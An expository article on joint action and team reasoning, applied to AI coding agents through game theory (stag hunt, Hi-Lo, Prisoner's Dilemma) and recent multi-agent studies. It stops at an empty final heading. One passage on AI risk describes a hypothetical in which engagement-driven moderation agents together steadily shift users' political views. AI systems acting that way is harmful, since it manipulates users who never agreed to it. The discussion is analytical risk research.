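# Collective agency and joint action among AI agents

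## Acting together and acting in parallel

Joint action is something several agents do together, as opposed to the sum of what each does. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs act jointly, unlike two strangers who happen to use the same stairs. Collective agency is the wider topic of whether, and in what sense, several agents can act as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* frames the basic problem as a kind of subtraction, asking what remains of a joint act once we take away each person's own contribution.

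The philosopher John Searle gave the standard example in 1990. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, each intending to reach it whatever the others do. In a second case, the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography has them all converge on the same spot. Searle allows that the bodily movements could be indistinguishable in the two cases, but only the dancers are doing something together. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes the passage and draws the usual conclusion that the difference must lie in the individuals' intentions or other attitudes, because everything else is the same. Searle himself held that each dancer has a special kind of intention, a "we-intention", which cannot be reduced to any set of ordinary intentions.

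It is a little quick to conclude from the matching movements that the difference between the two groups lies in the mind. The dancers had rehearsed and the picnickers had not, and the groups would have behaved differently if circumstances had changed. If the sun had come out halfway through, the picnickers would have gone back to their blankets and the dancers would have kept dancing. So the example shows that one stretch of outward behaviour cannot settle whether people act jointly. It leaves open whether a state of mind, a history or a wider pattern of behaviour settles it.

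Some philosophers also doubt that joint action has to be intended. Many people pursuing separate projects may together ruin a stretch of countryside that none of them could have ruined alone and none meant to ruin. Philosophers dispute whether these people acted jointly or the damage merely accumulated from their separate actions. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) uses leaves to distinguish two readings of a plural sentence. "The leaves fell from the tree" is true of each leaf, while "The leaves blocked the drain" is true of the leaves taken together, since no single leaf blocked it. Leaves are not agents, so a collective result is not enough for joint action.

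### The basic notions

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that chooses what to do in pursuit of a goal, such as a picnicker who runs to stay dry. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a task. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests and edits again if they fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often set such goals in ordinary language, and the agents use tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers. The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that break down tasks and collaborate. It is hard to tell whether "collaborate" here means more than working on parts of one task at the same time.

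An intention is more than a wish. Unlike someone who would merely like the house to look better, someone who intends to paint it on Saturday buys the paint on Friday and turns down an invitation for Saturday.

Strategy, payoff and Nash equilibrium are terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who set out after a stag and lose track of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. A strategy specifies what a player does at every point where they have to choose. Each hunter chooses only once, so "hunt the stag" is a complete strategy. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for a player. Each hunter gets 2 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for catching nothing. Each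 cell of the table lists the first hunter's payoff first.

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to the hare drops from 2 to 1. Both hunting hares is another, because a hunter who switches to the stag alone drops from 1 to 0. But the table omits the hunters' common plan, which a hunter abandons by turning to the hare. Two strangers who had never spoken but happened to be near the same stag would have the same table.

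A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

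Common knowledge does not supply what the picnickers lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) points out that even if you and I both intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and this is out in the open between us, we may still have two separate plans for two separate visits. Similarly, the picnickers can all see that everyone is running to the shelter, and they can steer around one another so well that nobody would gain by changing course. They then have common knowledge and an equilibrium, but they are still acting in parallel, each to get out of the rain.

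### The repository case

The same contrast arises for AI agents. Suppose two coding agents work on one program, whose files are kept in a shared repository. Agent A rewrites the database layer, which stores and retrieves records, and Agent B rewrites the interface that users see. When both have finished, automatic tests run on the whole program. Both agents score 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

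In version 1, each agent works from its own ticket, a written request for one piece of work. It may look at the other's latest changes and adapt to them, much as a picnicker avoids a collision, but it aims only to finish its own ticket. In version 2, the agents first agree on a design. Each tells the other about changes that affect the other's work, and when one gets stuck, the other helps.

Suppose the interface has to fetch customer records, and A's code can return them either as a list or as a dictionary, with each record filed under a name. If B's code expects the form that A's code returns, both agents get 1; otherwise, both get 0. These payoffs are the same in both versions. The finished code could also be identical if the agents in version 1 happened to make matching choices. Success doesn't distinguish version 2 either, since agents with an agreed design can still write bad code.

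In game-theoretic terms, messages are themselves moves, so the agents in version 2 play a longer game. But the message "I will return a list" does not change the value of any finished program to either agent, so the longer game ends in the same payoffs of one or zero. The two versions differ when something goes wrong. Suppose A finds halfway through that a list will be too slow and switches to a dictionary. If A has only its ticket to go by, it has finished once its own part works. Under the agreed design, A has a reason to tell B before B builds on the list, and B has a reason to expect A to do so.

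Something close to version 1 is already common. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied pull requests (proposed changes that wait for approval) by coding agents in 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two agent-written requests were open at the same time. The researchers then tried to merge one such pair from each of these repositories. The text clashed in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. The higher figure comes from only 115 pairs, in projects that use several kinds of agent, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap. A count of clashing text also misses cases like the list and the dictionary, where the edits merge cleanly and fail only when the program runs.

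Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested for failures of that kind. They gave two agents separate requests in one codebase and counted a success only if the combined program met both. Some pairs of requests were complementary, meaning the two halves had to agree on a shared interface. Others were contradictory, meaning both called for changes to the same code and the obvious solutions could not be merged, though a joint solution existed. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86% of the complementary pairs and 62% of the contradictory ones. Two agents unaware of each other solved 57% and 16%. This setup doesn't match version 1 exactly, because each agent knew only its own request, whereas A and B both stand to gain from the whole program.

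When the agents could exchange messages, success rose only to 63% and 20%. In some failed runs, the agents had agreed on a correct joint design, but each then left the merging to the other. Letting agents exchange messages is therefore not enough to turn version 1 into version 2.

### Three questions

What would be enough? The answers in the literature are hard to compare, partly because writers often run three questions together.

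Agent A can reason about what it should do, given what B will probably do, or it can work out what the two of them should do and then do its own part.

Agent A may intend only to close its ticket, or it may intend that it and the other agent deliver a working program.

Is the group itself an agent? That would require the pair to have beliefs and goals of its own and to act on them.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Representatives of rival parties can pass a law together although each acts for reasons that the other finds unacceptable, so people may share an intention without reasoning from a common point of view. (The philosopher Raimo Tuomela would deny that this is joint action in the full sense, which on his later view requires reasons that the whole group shares.) A state may also pursue an aim that the people who serve it do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia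 of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a graduate student in the United States whose rocket research the government funds to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and does not care who wins. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it but does not share its aim.

Ludwig separates the question of whether group agents exist, which belongs to ontology, from the question of what their members intend, which belongs to psychology. Ludwig adds that even a philosopher who believes in group agents needs an account of what the members intend, because a group does something intentionally only if its members intend something too. But people can intentionally act together without forming a group agent. Two people can carry a sofa together without anyone supposing that the pair is a third agent.

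Butterfill and Sinigaglia also separate two questions: what distinguishes joint action from parallel action, and which states of the agents cause joint action. Most accounts answer both by naming some kind of intention. If the questions can be answered separately, researchers might be able to establish that several agents are acting jointly before knowing which internal states are responsible. This would help with language models, because it is unclear whether any of their internal states count as intentions.

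Successful coordination does not settle any of the three questions. In the experiments of *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that had not been told about any other agent read a partner's intermediate result from a memory store. Their instructions described the store as a convenience for their own use. Pairs succeeded only by using the store, but the paper notes that its measurements do not establish an intention to coordinate.

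### Why the answer matters for AI

The distinction matters in practice partly because it changes what an observer predicts. If B crashes, an observer who thinks A is working on its own ticket will expect A to finish and stop, while one who thinks A and B are acting jointly will expect A to step in. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), a group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

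Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents contribute to a harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that tracing an outcome to its cause is mostly a matter of keeping records when only one agent is involved. A system of several agents can behave in ways that no agent does in isolation, so there may be no single fault to find. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes one form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which the group is responsible for an outcome but no individual member is. Lawyers have begun to borrow from the theory of joint action. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies the philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for acting jointly to harm done by an AI agent to the person using it. It argues that the user believes in a shared plan while the agent only behaves as if there were one, and that harm arises where the user's belief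 and the agent's behavior diverge. The paper also asserts that current AI systems cannot form we-intentions or take part in genuine common knowledge. The source it cites for this dates from 2004, long before agents built on language models, so the claim needs a new argument.

Another worry is that simple agents may form a collective with goals that none of them has. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a harmless example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward signal. One component, the actor, picks whatever action another component, the critic, rates highest. The critic only tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither aims at the reward, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a less harmless hypothetical case in which moderation programs on a social network, each built only to raise engagement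 or filter out unwanted posts, together steadily shift users' political views. The paper reports no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents as of February 2025, and warns that such cases would be difficult to identify.

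## What shared payoffs leave undecided

In the stag hunt, a cautious hunter has a reason to settle for the hare, because the hare is certain and the stag depends on someone else. The game of Hi-Lo has no such safe option. Two players each choose high or low without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 if they choose differently.

| | Second player: high | Second player: low |
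|---|---|---|
| **First player: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The repository case becomes a Hi-Lo game if the agents' score also rewards speed. Suppose Agent A and Agent B must each choose a list or a dictionary for the customer records before seeing the other's code. If both choose dictionaries, the program runs fast and each agent scores 2. If both choose lists, it runs slowly and each scores 1. If they choose differently, it crashes and each scores 0. Both agents want the same outcome and know what it is, yet it is surprisingly hard to prove that a rational agent should choose the dictionary.

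The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. Either both choose high or both choose low. A player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2 in the first case, and 0 instead of 1 in the second.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If B chooses high with probability p, A expects 2p from high and 1 − p from low. These are equal when p = 1/3, so A then does equally well with either choice. If A also chooses high with probability 1/3, the same is true for B. Each player then expects only 2/3, which is worse than either pure equilibrium. But 1/3 is a useful threshold, because A does better choosing high if it thinks B is more than 1/3 likely to choose high, and low if it thinks B is less likely than that.

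### Why rationality is not enough

In game theory, a rational player chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the others. Suppose A and B are both rational and both know the table, and that all this is common knowledge. A now tries to work out what to do.

Choosing high is best for A if B is likely enough to choose high, so A has to predict B's choice. B is rational, so B will choose high if B thinks A is likely enough to do the same. A therefore has to know what B expects of A, but B forms that expectation by asking what A expects of B. Each further layer of common knowledge adds another conditional statement, and none of these statements establishes what either agent will choose.

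Both players can choose low without contradicting any of the theory's assumptions. Suppose A chooses low because it expects B to choose low, B chooses low because it expects A to, each knows this about the other, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Both players are rational and their beliefs are correct, so "choose high" cannot follow from the assumptions. Gold and Sugden (2007) argue in *Theories of Team Agency* that the formal theory gives no basis for the seemingly obvious inference that both players should choose high because they prefer two highs to two lows.

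*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) discusses an argument for choosing high that contradicts its own premise. A has no idea what B will do, so A gives each of B's options a probability of one half. High is then worth 1 and low is worth 1/2, so A chooses high. But B can follow this reasoning and would then choose high for certain, which contradicts the probability of one half that A started from. High is an even better reply when B is certain to choose high, so A should still choose it, but this argument doesn't justify the choice because its premise is false.

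Nearly everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses high, so people must be relying on something that these assumptions leave out.

### Better motives

Perhaps the players need to care about each other. The natural test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfishness leads to the worse outcome. In Gold and Sugden's version, two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 6 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (10 rather than 8, or 6 rather than 0), yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

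Now suppose both players care only about the pair's average payoff. A mismatch is then worth 5 to each of them, the average of 10 and 0.

| | Second player: cooperate | Second player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **First player: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to cooperating, but defecting is still the best reply to defecting. Subtracting 5 from every payoff doesn't affect the choice, and it leaves 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if they do different things. This is another Hi-Lo game. The players are no longer competing, but they still have no proof that they should cooperate.

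The result in this example depends on the payoffs. In the most familiar Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a mismatch gives 5 and 0. The pair's average payoffs are therefore 3, 1 and 2.5. Gold and Colman write that this game also turns into Hi-Lo, but after averaging, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Averaging leaves a coordination problem only when a mismatch is worse for the pair than mutual defection. Concern for the pair can therefore solve some Prisoner's Dilemmas on its own.

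Caring about the other player's payoff doesn't solve Hi-Lo. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so any weighted average of them is the same number. A dislike of inequality doesn't help either, because no outcome is unequal. Gold and Sugden also consider reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, but it doesn't rule out both players choosing low. When they do, each is doing the other as much good as it can, given the other's choice, so neither has a grievance or a reason to switch.

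One can set out the whole argument as follows.

1. A rational individual chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do.
2. The payoffs already include everything the players care about.
3. Neither the payoffs nor common knowledge of rationality gives a player reason to expect high from the other.
4. The players reason without limit, and nobody advises them.
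5. No credible change in the payoffs gets rid of the equilibrium in which both choose low.

Individual rationality therefore does not require a player to choose high. Gold and Sugden conclude that the question has to change from "What should I do?" to "What should we do?", which is the starting point of team reasoning. Critics have disputed nearly every step of their argument.

### What a payoff means

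The economist Ken Binmore objects to changing the payoffs at all while analysing a game. On this view, a payoff records what a player would choose, all things considered, rather than money or points. If a player's payoff is 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 8 for cooperating, the player would defect on learning that the other was going to cooperate, so somebody who cooperates anyway cannot have had those payoffs. Gold and Sugden quote Binmore's verdict that the argument for cooperating is "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If real people cooperate, the table must have listed their winnings and left out their other motives.

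Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts that rational players defect in a true Prisoner's Dilemma but denies that their choices could define the payoffs. Playing the game produces only one of the four possible outcomes, so it cannot show how a player ranks the other three. Players also choose without knowing each other's choice, so finding out what someone would do against a known defector means putting them in a different situation. The payoffs must therefore represent preferences that players have before they play.

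This dispute matters less for Hi-Lo than it seems. Even if Binmore is right that the numbers 2, 1 and 0 already include every motive, the game still has two equilibria, and no further motive remains to select one of them. Binmore's main disagreement with Gold and Sugden is about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden agree that payoffs measure what a player is trying to achieve, but they take the numbers in the table to measure what the player wants *as an individual*. The same player may have different payoffs when acting as one of a pair.

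In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) argues that people settle on one equilibrium among several through social norms, which evolved in the games they play repeatedly. On his account, beginners in a laboratory cooperate because the set-up reminds them of such a game. Most stop with practice, and in experiments on contributing to a common fund, about 90% of subjects end up giving nothing. A norm of choosing high would solve Hi-Lo, but it would come from the players' history, and two strangers with the same payoffs might have a different norm or none.

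### A rule for choosing between equilibria

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed making payoff dominance part of the definition of rationality. Under this principle, rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone whenever there is one. According to Gold and Colman, even Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a stopgap.

Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, gives two reasons to doubt the rule that players should choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The first is that an equilibrium gives a player reason to choose high only if they expect the other to choose high, even when it is the better equilibrium. The second, from Martin Hollis and Robert Sugden, is that doing what is best for everyone is a principle for players who already think of themselves as a team. The rule ranks *pairs* of choices, and no individual player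 can choose a pair.

Harsanyi later dropped the rule because of an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In Aumann's stag hunt, the hunters get 9 each if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 8 if the other goes for the stag and 7 if both go for hares, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. So going for the stag is worthwhile only if a hunter is at least 7/8 sure that the other will too. Talking beforehand does not help, because each hunter benefits if the other goes for the stag, even if it plans to go for a hare itself. A promise to hunt the stag is therefore no evidence that the hunter will do so.

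Aumann's argument doesn't count against payoff dominance in Hi-Lo, because a player who meant to choose low would want the other to choose low too, and so would have no motive to announce "high". It is still unclear whether payoff dominance is a rule of individual rationality or tacitly assumes that the players are asking what they should do as a group.

### Limited reasoning and outside advice

Cognitive hierarchy models drop the assumption that players reason without limit. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players assume that they face a level-0 player, so they expect a payoff of 1 from high and 1/2 from low, and choose high. Level-2 players assume that they face a level-1 player, so they also choose high, as do players at every higher level.

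This gets the behaviour right, but Gold and Colman object that a level-1 player treats the other player as a tossed coin rather than as someone who can think. The prediction also depends on how level-0 players are assumed to choose. If they chose low more than two-thirds of the time, level-1 players would choose low, and so would everyone above them. The model may well explain why people choose high, but it doesn't show that they have a good reason to.

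In some other models, players reason as if their choices were linked. A player might expect the other to make the same choice it does, so that choosing high brings 2 and choosing low brings 1. The usual objection is that this mistakes correlation for causation, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. Alternatively, each player might choose what the two would have agreed on if they had been able to talk, which would surely have been high. But they made no agreement, and an imaginary one gives neither player reason to expect the other to keep it.

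In a correlated equilibrium, an outside source, such as a mediator or a traffic light, recommends an act to each player, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. Advising both players to choose high meets this definition. So does advising both to choose low, because a player who disobeys alone gets 0 instead of 1. So does tossing a coin in public and telling both to choose high on heads and low on tails, which gives them 1.5 each on average. The definition therefore does not single out one piece of advice. The payoffs also don't give a player a reason to obey, because if each expected the other to do the opposite of what it was told, each would do best by doing the opposite too. A good adviser would recommend high, but it would first have to ask what the two players should do.

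### A payoff for taking part

Duijf proves that the usual kinds of credible change in the payoffs cannot help, but also gives an example of a credible change that does.

The proofs cover three broad families of motives: concern for equality, weighted concern for oneself and others, and kindness measured against what a player could have done instead. With weighted concern, no choice of weights removes the bad equilibrium in Hi-Lo while keeping the good one. Both players always receive the same payoff, so weighting the payoffs just multiplies each one by the sum of the weights. If that sum is positive or zero, both choosing low is still an equilibrium, and if it is negative, both choosing high no longer is.

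The exception is a player who cares about the group actions it takes part in. Its new payoff has two parts:

γ × (its own original payoff) + δ × (the best group result that its own choice could be part of)

The weights γ and δ are zero or more. If γ = 0 and δ = 1, choosing high in Hi-Lo is worth 2 whatever the other player does, because high could be part of a result worth 2. Low is worth only 1, since the best result it could be part of is worth 1. High is therefore always the better choice, and neither player has to work out what the other expects them to do.

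Duijf's general theorem assumes that every player belongs to the team and that one combination of acts is uniquely best for it. If players give no weight to their own payoffs (γ = 0) and δ is positive, that combination is the only Nash equilibrium. If they also care about their own payoffs, δ has to be large enough for this to hold. In Hi-Lo, δ has to exceed γ. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, where the group's result is the average payoff, cooperating is best whatever the other player does once δ is more than three times γ.

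Duijf concludes that team reasoning can count as one kind of payoff transformation, but that many other transformations permit acts that team reasoning rules out. Treating team reasoning this way makes payoffs depend on more than what happens. If A chooses the dictionary and B the list, the program crashes for both, but A's payoff is 2 and B's is 1. Gold and Sugden had written only that it was hard to see how a transformation could *credibly* single out high, so whether Duijf's conclusion answers them depends largely on whether one finds such a payoff credible.

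Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that nobody had doubted that some transformation could reproduce the right choices. Colman proves that a simple one can mimic any theory that predicts what players will do. If a theory said that players follow their horoscopes, for instance, a transformation could mimic it by giving each player a payoff of 1 for doing what the theory predicts and 0 for anything else. Self-interested players would then behave exactly as predicted, even though the theory does not explain their choices by self-interest. The payoff has to depend on the player's own act. If both players got 1 only when both chose high, both choosing low would still be an equilibrium, since neither could gain by switching alone. Colman also objects that the formula leaves out the switch from "I" to "we", and that there is nothing to transform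 if the original payoffs already represent what the players want.

Duijf's formula is less arbitrary than the horoscope. Once one knows what the team wants, it gives a prediction for every game with a uniquely best combination of acts, and it might predict new cases well, which is Binmore's test for any made-up utility function. But to compute the second part of its payoff, a player has to survey the combinations that its act could belong to and find the best one for the group, which is most of what a player does in asking "What should we do?". Duijf also leaves open whether team preferences can exist without team reasoning. So one can repair the payoff model to give the right choice in Hi-Lo, but this repair builds the group's question into each member's payoff.

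### Agents trained on a common reward

Developers who train several agents together often give them all the same reward, which puts the agents in the position of the Hi-Lo players. Their interests are perfectly aligned, but this doesn't guarantee that they will settle on the same option. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating such a team as a single decision-maker. That approach works for a central planner that chooses every agent's action, since it need only compare the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and 0. It fails for agents that learn separately, because each controls only its own action.

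Separate learners can move steadily away from the best outcome. Suppose A and B choose high with probabilities p and q, and each keeps adjusting its own probability in whichever direction raises their expected reward, 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). As A raises p, the reward changes at a rate of 3q − 1. If q is below 1/3, this rate is negative, so A learns to choose high less often, and B does the same if p is below 1/3. Two agents that both start below 1/3 therefore end up choosing low every time. If both start at 1/5, their shared reward rises steadily from 0.72 to 1, but never reaches the 2 they would get by both choosing high.

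*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves a similar result for a game that unfolds over time (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). An agent that stays gets a safe reward of 1. An agent that leaves by itself gets 0 while it waits for the other. If both leave, they meet and move to a high-reward state. When both rarely leave, one that does will nearly always be alone, so both learn to stay.

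*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to help agents with a common reward reach the best outcome. In its grid game, the best meeting place is risky because a small slip by the other agent brings a penalty of 10, and ordinary learners tend to gather at a worse but safer spot. Optimistic learners give extra weight to the good outcomes an act might lead to, and they reach the best place more reliably. This weighting is close to Duijf's payoff for taking part, which values an act by the best result it could be part of. The method changes how each agent evaluates its acts but not the common reward.

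*DICE* (2026) reports that systems of language-model agents keep selecting worse equilibria, and shows that the resulting loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In Hi-Lo, a pair that ends up on low in one round out of ten loses 10 points per agent every hundred rounds, even though neither agent ever makes a bad reply to the other.

Language models bring habits to a game as well as a reward, and copies of one model share the same habits. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of thirteen models play single rounds without communicating. Each copy knew that its counterparts were running the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. The benchmark for "beating Nash" was the worst symmetric equilibrium, so in a game like Hi-Lo a pair can beat it just by settling on the better equilibrium.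 The payoffs don't guarantee that choice, and Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that copies make it because they tend to find the same option obvious. This similarity hurts when the players need to do different things. In such games, several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible result. Both copies wanted to divide the roles, but neither could tell which role to take.

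## Team reasoning, or choosing as "we"

In Michael Bacharach's definition, quoted in the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a team reasoner works out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team and then does its part. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner starts by looking for the pair of choices that would be best for the two players together, rather than by predicting the other player's choice. The best pair is high and high, so it chooses high. The economists Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory of this kind of reasoning.

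Game theorists wanted a valid argument for "I should choose high", and team reasoning may seem to simply assume that conclusion. Gold and Sugden respond by writing the reasoning out as schemas, lists of premises followed by a conclusion, so that a critic can say which premise is wrong.

### From "I" to "we"

The schemas are instrumental, meaning that each starts from a given goal and ends with what an agent should do to achieve it. Gold and Sugden call a schema valid if agents who reason by it tend to succeed, as measured by the payoffs. Suppose Agent A has to choose between a list and a dictionary for the customer records, with the scores from the Hi-Lo version. An argument from individual rationality would run as follows.

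1. I must choose a list or a dictionary.
2. Agent B will choose a dictionary, so a dictionary will score 2 and a list will score 0.
3. I want the higher score.

Therefore, I should choose the dictionary.

The argument from collective rationality has the same form, but "we" replaces "I".

1. We must choose one of four combinations of lists and dictionaries.
2. Two dictionaries will score 2, two lists will score 1, and either mismatch will score 0.
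3. We want the highest score.

Therefore, we should both choose dictionaries.

In Hi-Lo, the individual argument depends on a fact about B that A lacks. A can make the collective argument without predicting B's choice, because that argument is about the whole combination of choices.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, a player can conclude both "I should defect" and "We should not both defect". Gold and Sugden address this apparent conflict by arguing that no consistent set of premises leads to both conclusions. Each argument presupposes a different unit of agency, meaning whoever the question "What should be done?" is about. The individual argument presupposes that I am a complete agent with my own aims, while the collective argument presupposes that you and I together make up one agent. Someone may feel drawn to both, but instrumental reasoning cannot settle which to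 follow, just as it cannot settle which of two incompatible things a person should want more.

This removes the contradiction, though the player still has to take one standpoint or the other. Gold and Sugden leave open whether groups are agents in any deeper sense.

### Simple team reasoning

To make the unit of agency explicit, Gold and Sugden add a premise about it. An agent identifies with a group when it thinks of the group as a single unit of agency with a single objective. Let U be a number that measures how well an outcome meets that objective. From the group's viewpoint, simple team reasoning is then:

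1. We are the members of this group.
2. Each of us identifies with it.
3. Each of us wants U to be as high as possible.
4. Exactly one combination of actions makes U highest.

Therefore, each of us should do our own part of that combination.

At a meeting, someone could read out each premise and everyone present could agree to it. Agents who choose separately have no such meeting, so the version for a single member relies on common knowledge of the premises instead.

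1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that every member identifies with the group.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge which combination, and no other, makes U highest.

Therefore, I should do my part of that combination.

If the group has only one member, this reduces to ordinary individual reasoning. In Hi-Lo, U is naturally the players' shared payoff, so each player concludes that it should choose high. The argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma also assumes that mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the pair. This is true if U is the average payoff (8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 5 for a mismatch), in which case both players should cooperate.

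The conclusion does not depend on what each agent expects the others to do, so it avoids the regress of best replies. However, the schema does not select between two equally good combinations of actions, as when copies of a language model must divide two roles and it does not matter which copy takes which.

A sceptic may also doubt the last step, from what we should do to what I should do. Bacharach thought this step was a matter of logic, since if two people approaching each other should both pass on the left, then each should pass on the left. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, concedes that not everyone accepts this rule, but points out that individual decision theory has the same gap. A plan that is good for a person over a week works only if they carry out each day's part, and on the day they may have other incentives. The step from "we" to "I" looks most doubtful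 when the other person is not going to do their part. Simple team reasoning avoids such cases by assuming it is common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group.

### Members who do not identify with the group

Restricted team reasoning drops that assumption and covers cases where only some members identify with the group. These members are called the team, and each knows who else is on it. They look for the combination of their own actions that is best for the whole group, given what the other members will do.

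Suppose a third agent, C, also handles customer records, and its developer has set it to always use lists. The program runs only if all three agents make the same choice, and it scores 2 with dictionaries and 1 with lists. Three dictionaries would still be best for the group, but C rules that out, so A and B should use lists. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed a moral theory of this form in 1980, in which people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences possible given what the non-cooperators do.

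Restricted reasoning can leave the reasoner worse off. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoff is 2.5 if one player cooperates and 1 if neither does. A team reasoner who knows that the other player will defect should therefore cooperate, getting 0 while the defector gets 5. With payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the same reasoner should defect, because cooperating alone lowers the average from 6 to 5.

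Agents often don't know who identifies with the group. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoning assumes that each agent identifies with it with probability ω, independently of the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that does not identify with the group defects. The team reasoners look for the best protocol. A protocol is a plan that assigns an action to every agent, but only those who identify with the group will follow it.

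They also need a weaker kind of common knowledge, since they do not know who else is on the team. Gold and Sugden compare such a team to an underground organisation whose recruits all swear the same oath. A member may not know whether a stranger belongs, but knows that any stranger who does belong knows the oath and knows that other members know it too.

Take the protocol "cooperate if you identify with the group", with group payoffs of 8, 6 and 5.

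| Who identifies with the group | Probability | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | ω² | 8 |
| Exactly one agent | 2ω(1 − ω) | 5 |
| Neither agent | (1 − ω)² | 6 |

The expected group payoff is 8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)², which simplifies to 4ω² − 2ω + 6. Mutual defection always yields 6, so the protocol is better only if ω is greater than 1/2. When ω is 0.25, the protocol yields 5.75, its lowest value, because cooperators usually meet defectors. When ω is 0.8, it yields 6.96. A protocol on which only one of the two agents cooperates yields 6 − ω, which is always worse than mutual defection.

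These values describe the situation before either agent knows whether it will identify with the group. An agent that already identifies with the group might calculate differently. If both agents follow the cooperative protocol, this agent can expect a group payoff of 8ω + 5(1 − ω), or 5 + 3ω, which is more than 6 when ω is above 1/3. At ω = 0.4, it expects 6.2 and so favors the protocol. Calculated in advance, however, the expected payoff is only 5.84, so the protocol is a bad rule to give to both agents. The two figures differ because the agent's own calculation leaves out the cases in which it would have defected against a cooperating partner. Bacharach's theory uses the advance calculation, which is also the relevant one for a developer writing a single rule for many agents.

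With the familiar payoffs, cooperation is the best protocol for every ω above zero, because even a player who cooperates alone raises the average payoff. The choice of U therefore matters as much as the value of ω. Bacharach expected a group's objective to rank one outcome above another if it was better for some members and worse for none, but he left it to experimenters to find out how groups weigh one member's loss against another's gain.

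Bacharach used the theory to explain why players disagree about whether to cooperate. Gold and Sugden cite a review by David Sally in which 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperated in anonymous, unrepeated Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money. If some players saw the game as a problem "for us" and the rest saw it as a problem "for me", both groups could have reasoned correctly. The split is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because altruism or an expectation that others will cooperate could also produce it.

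### Sugden's assurance condition

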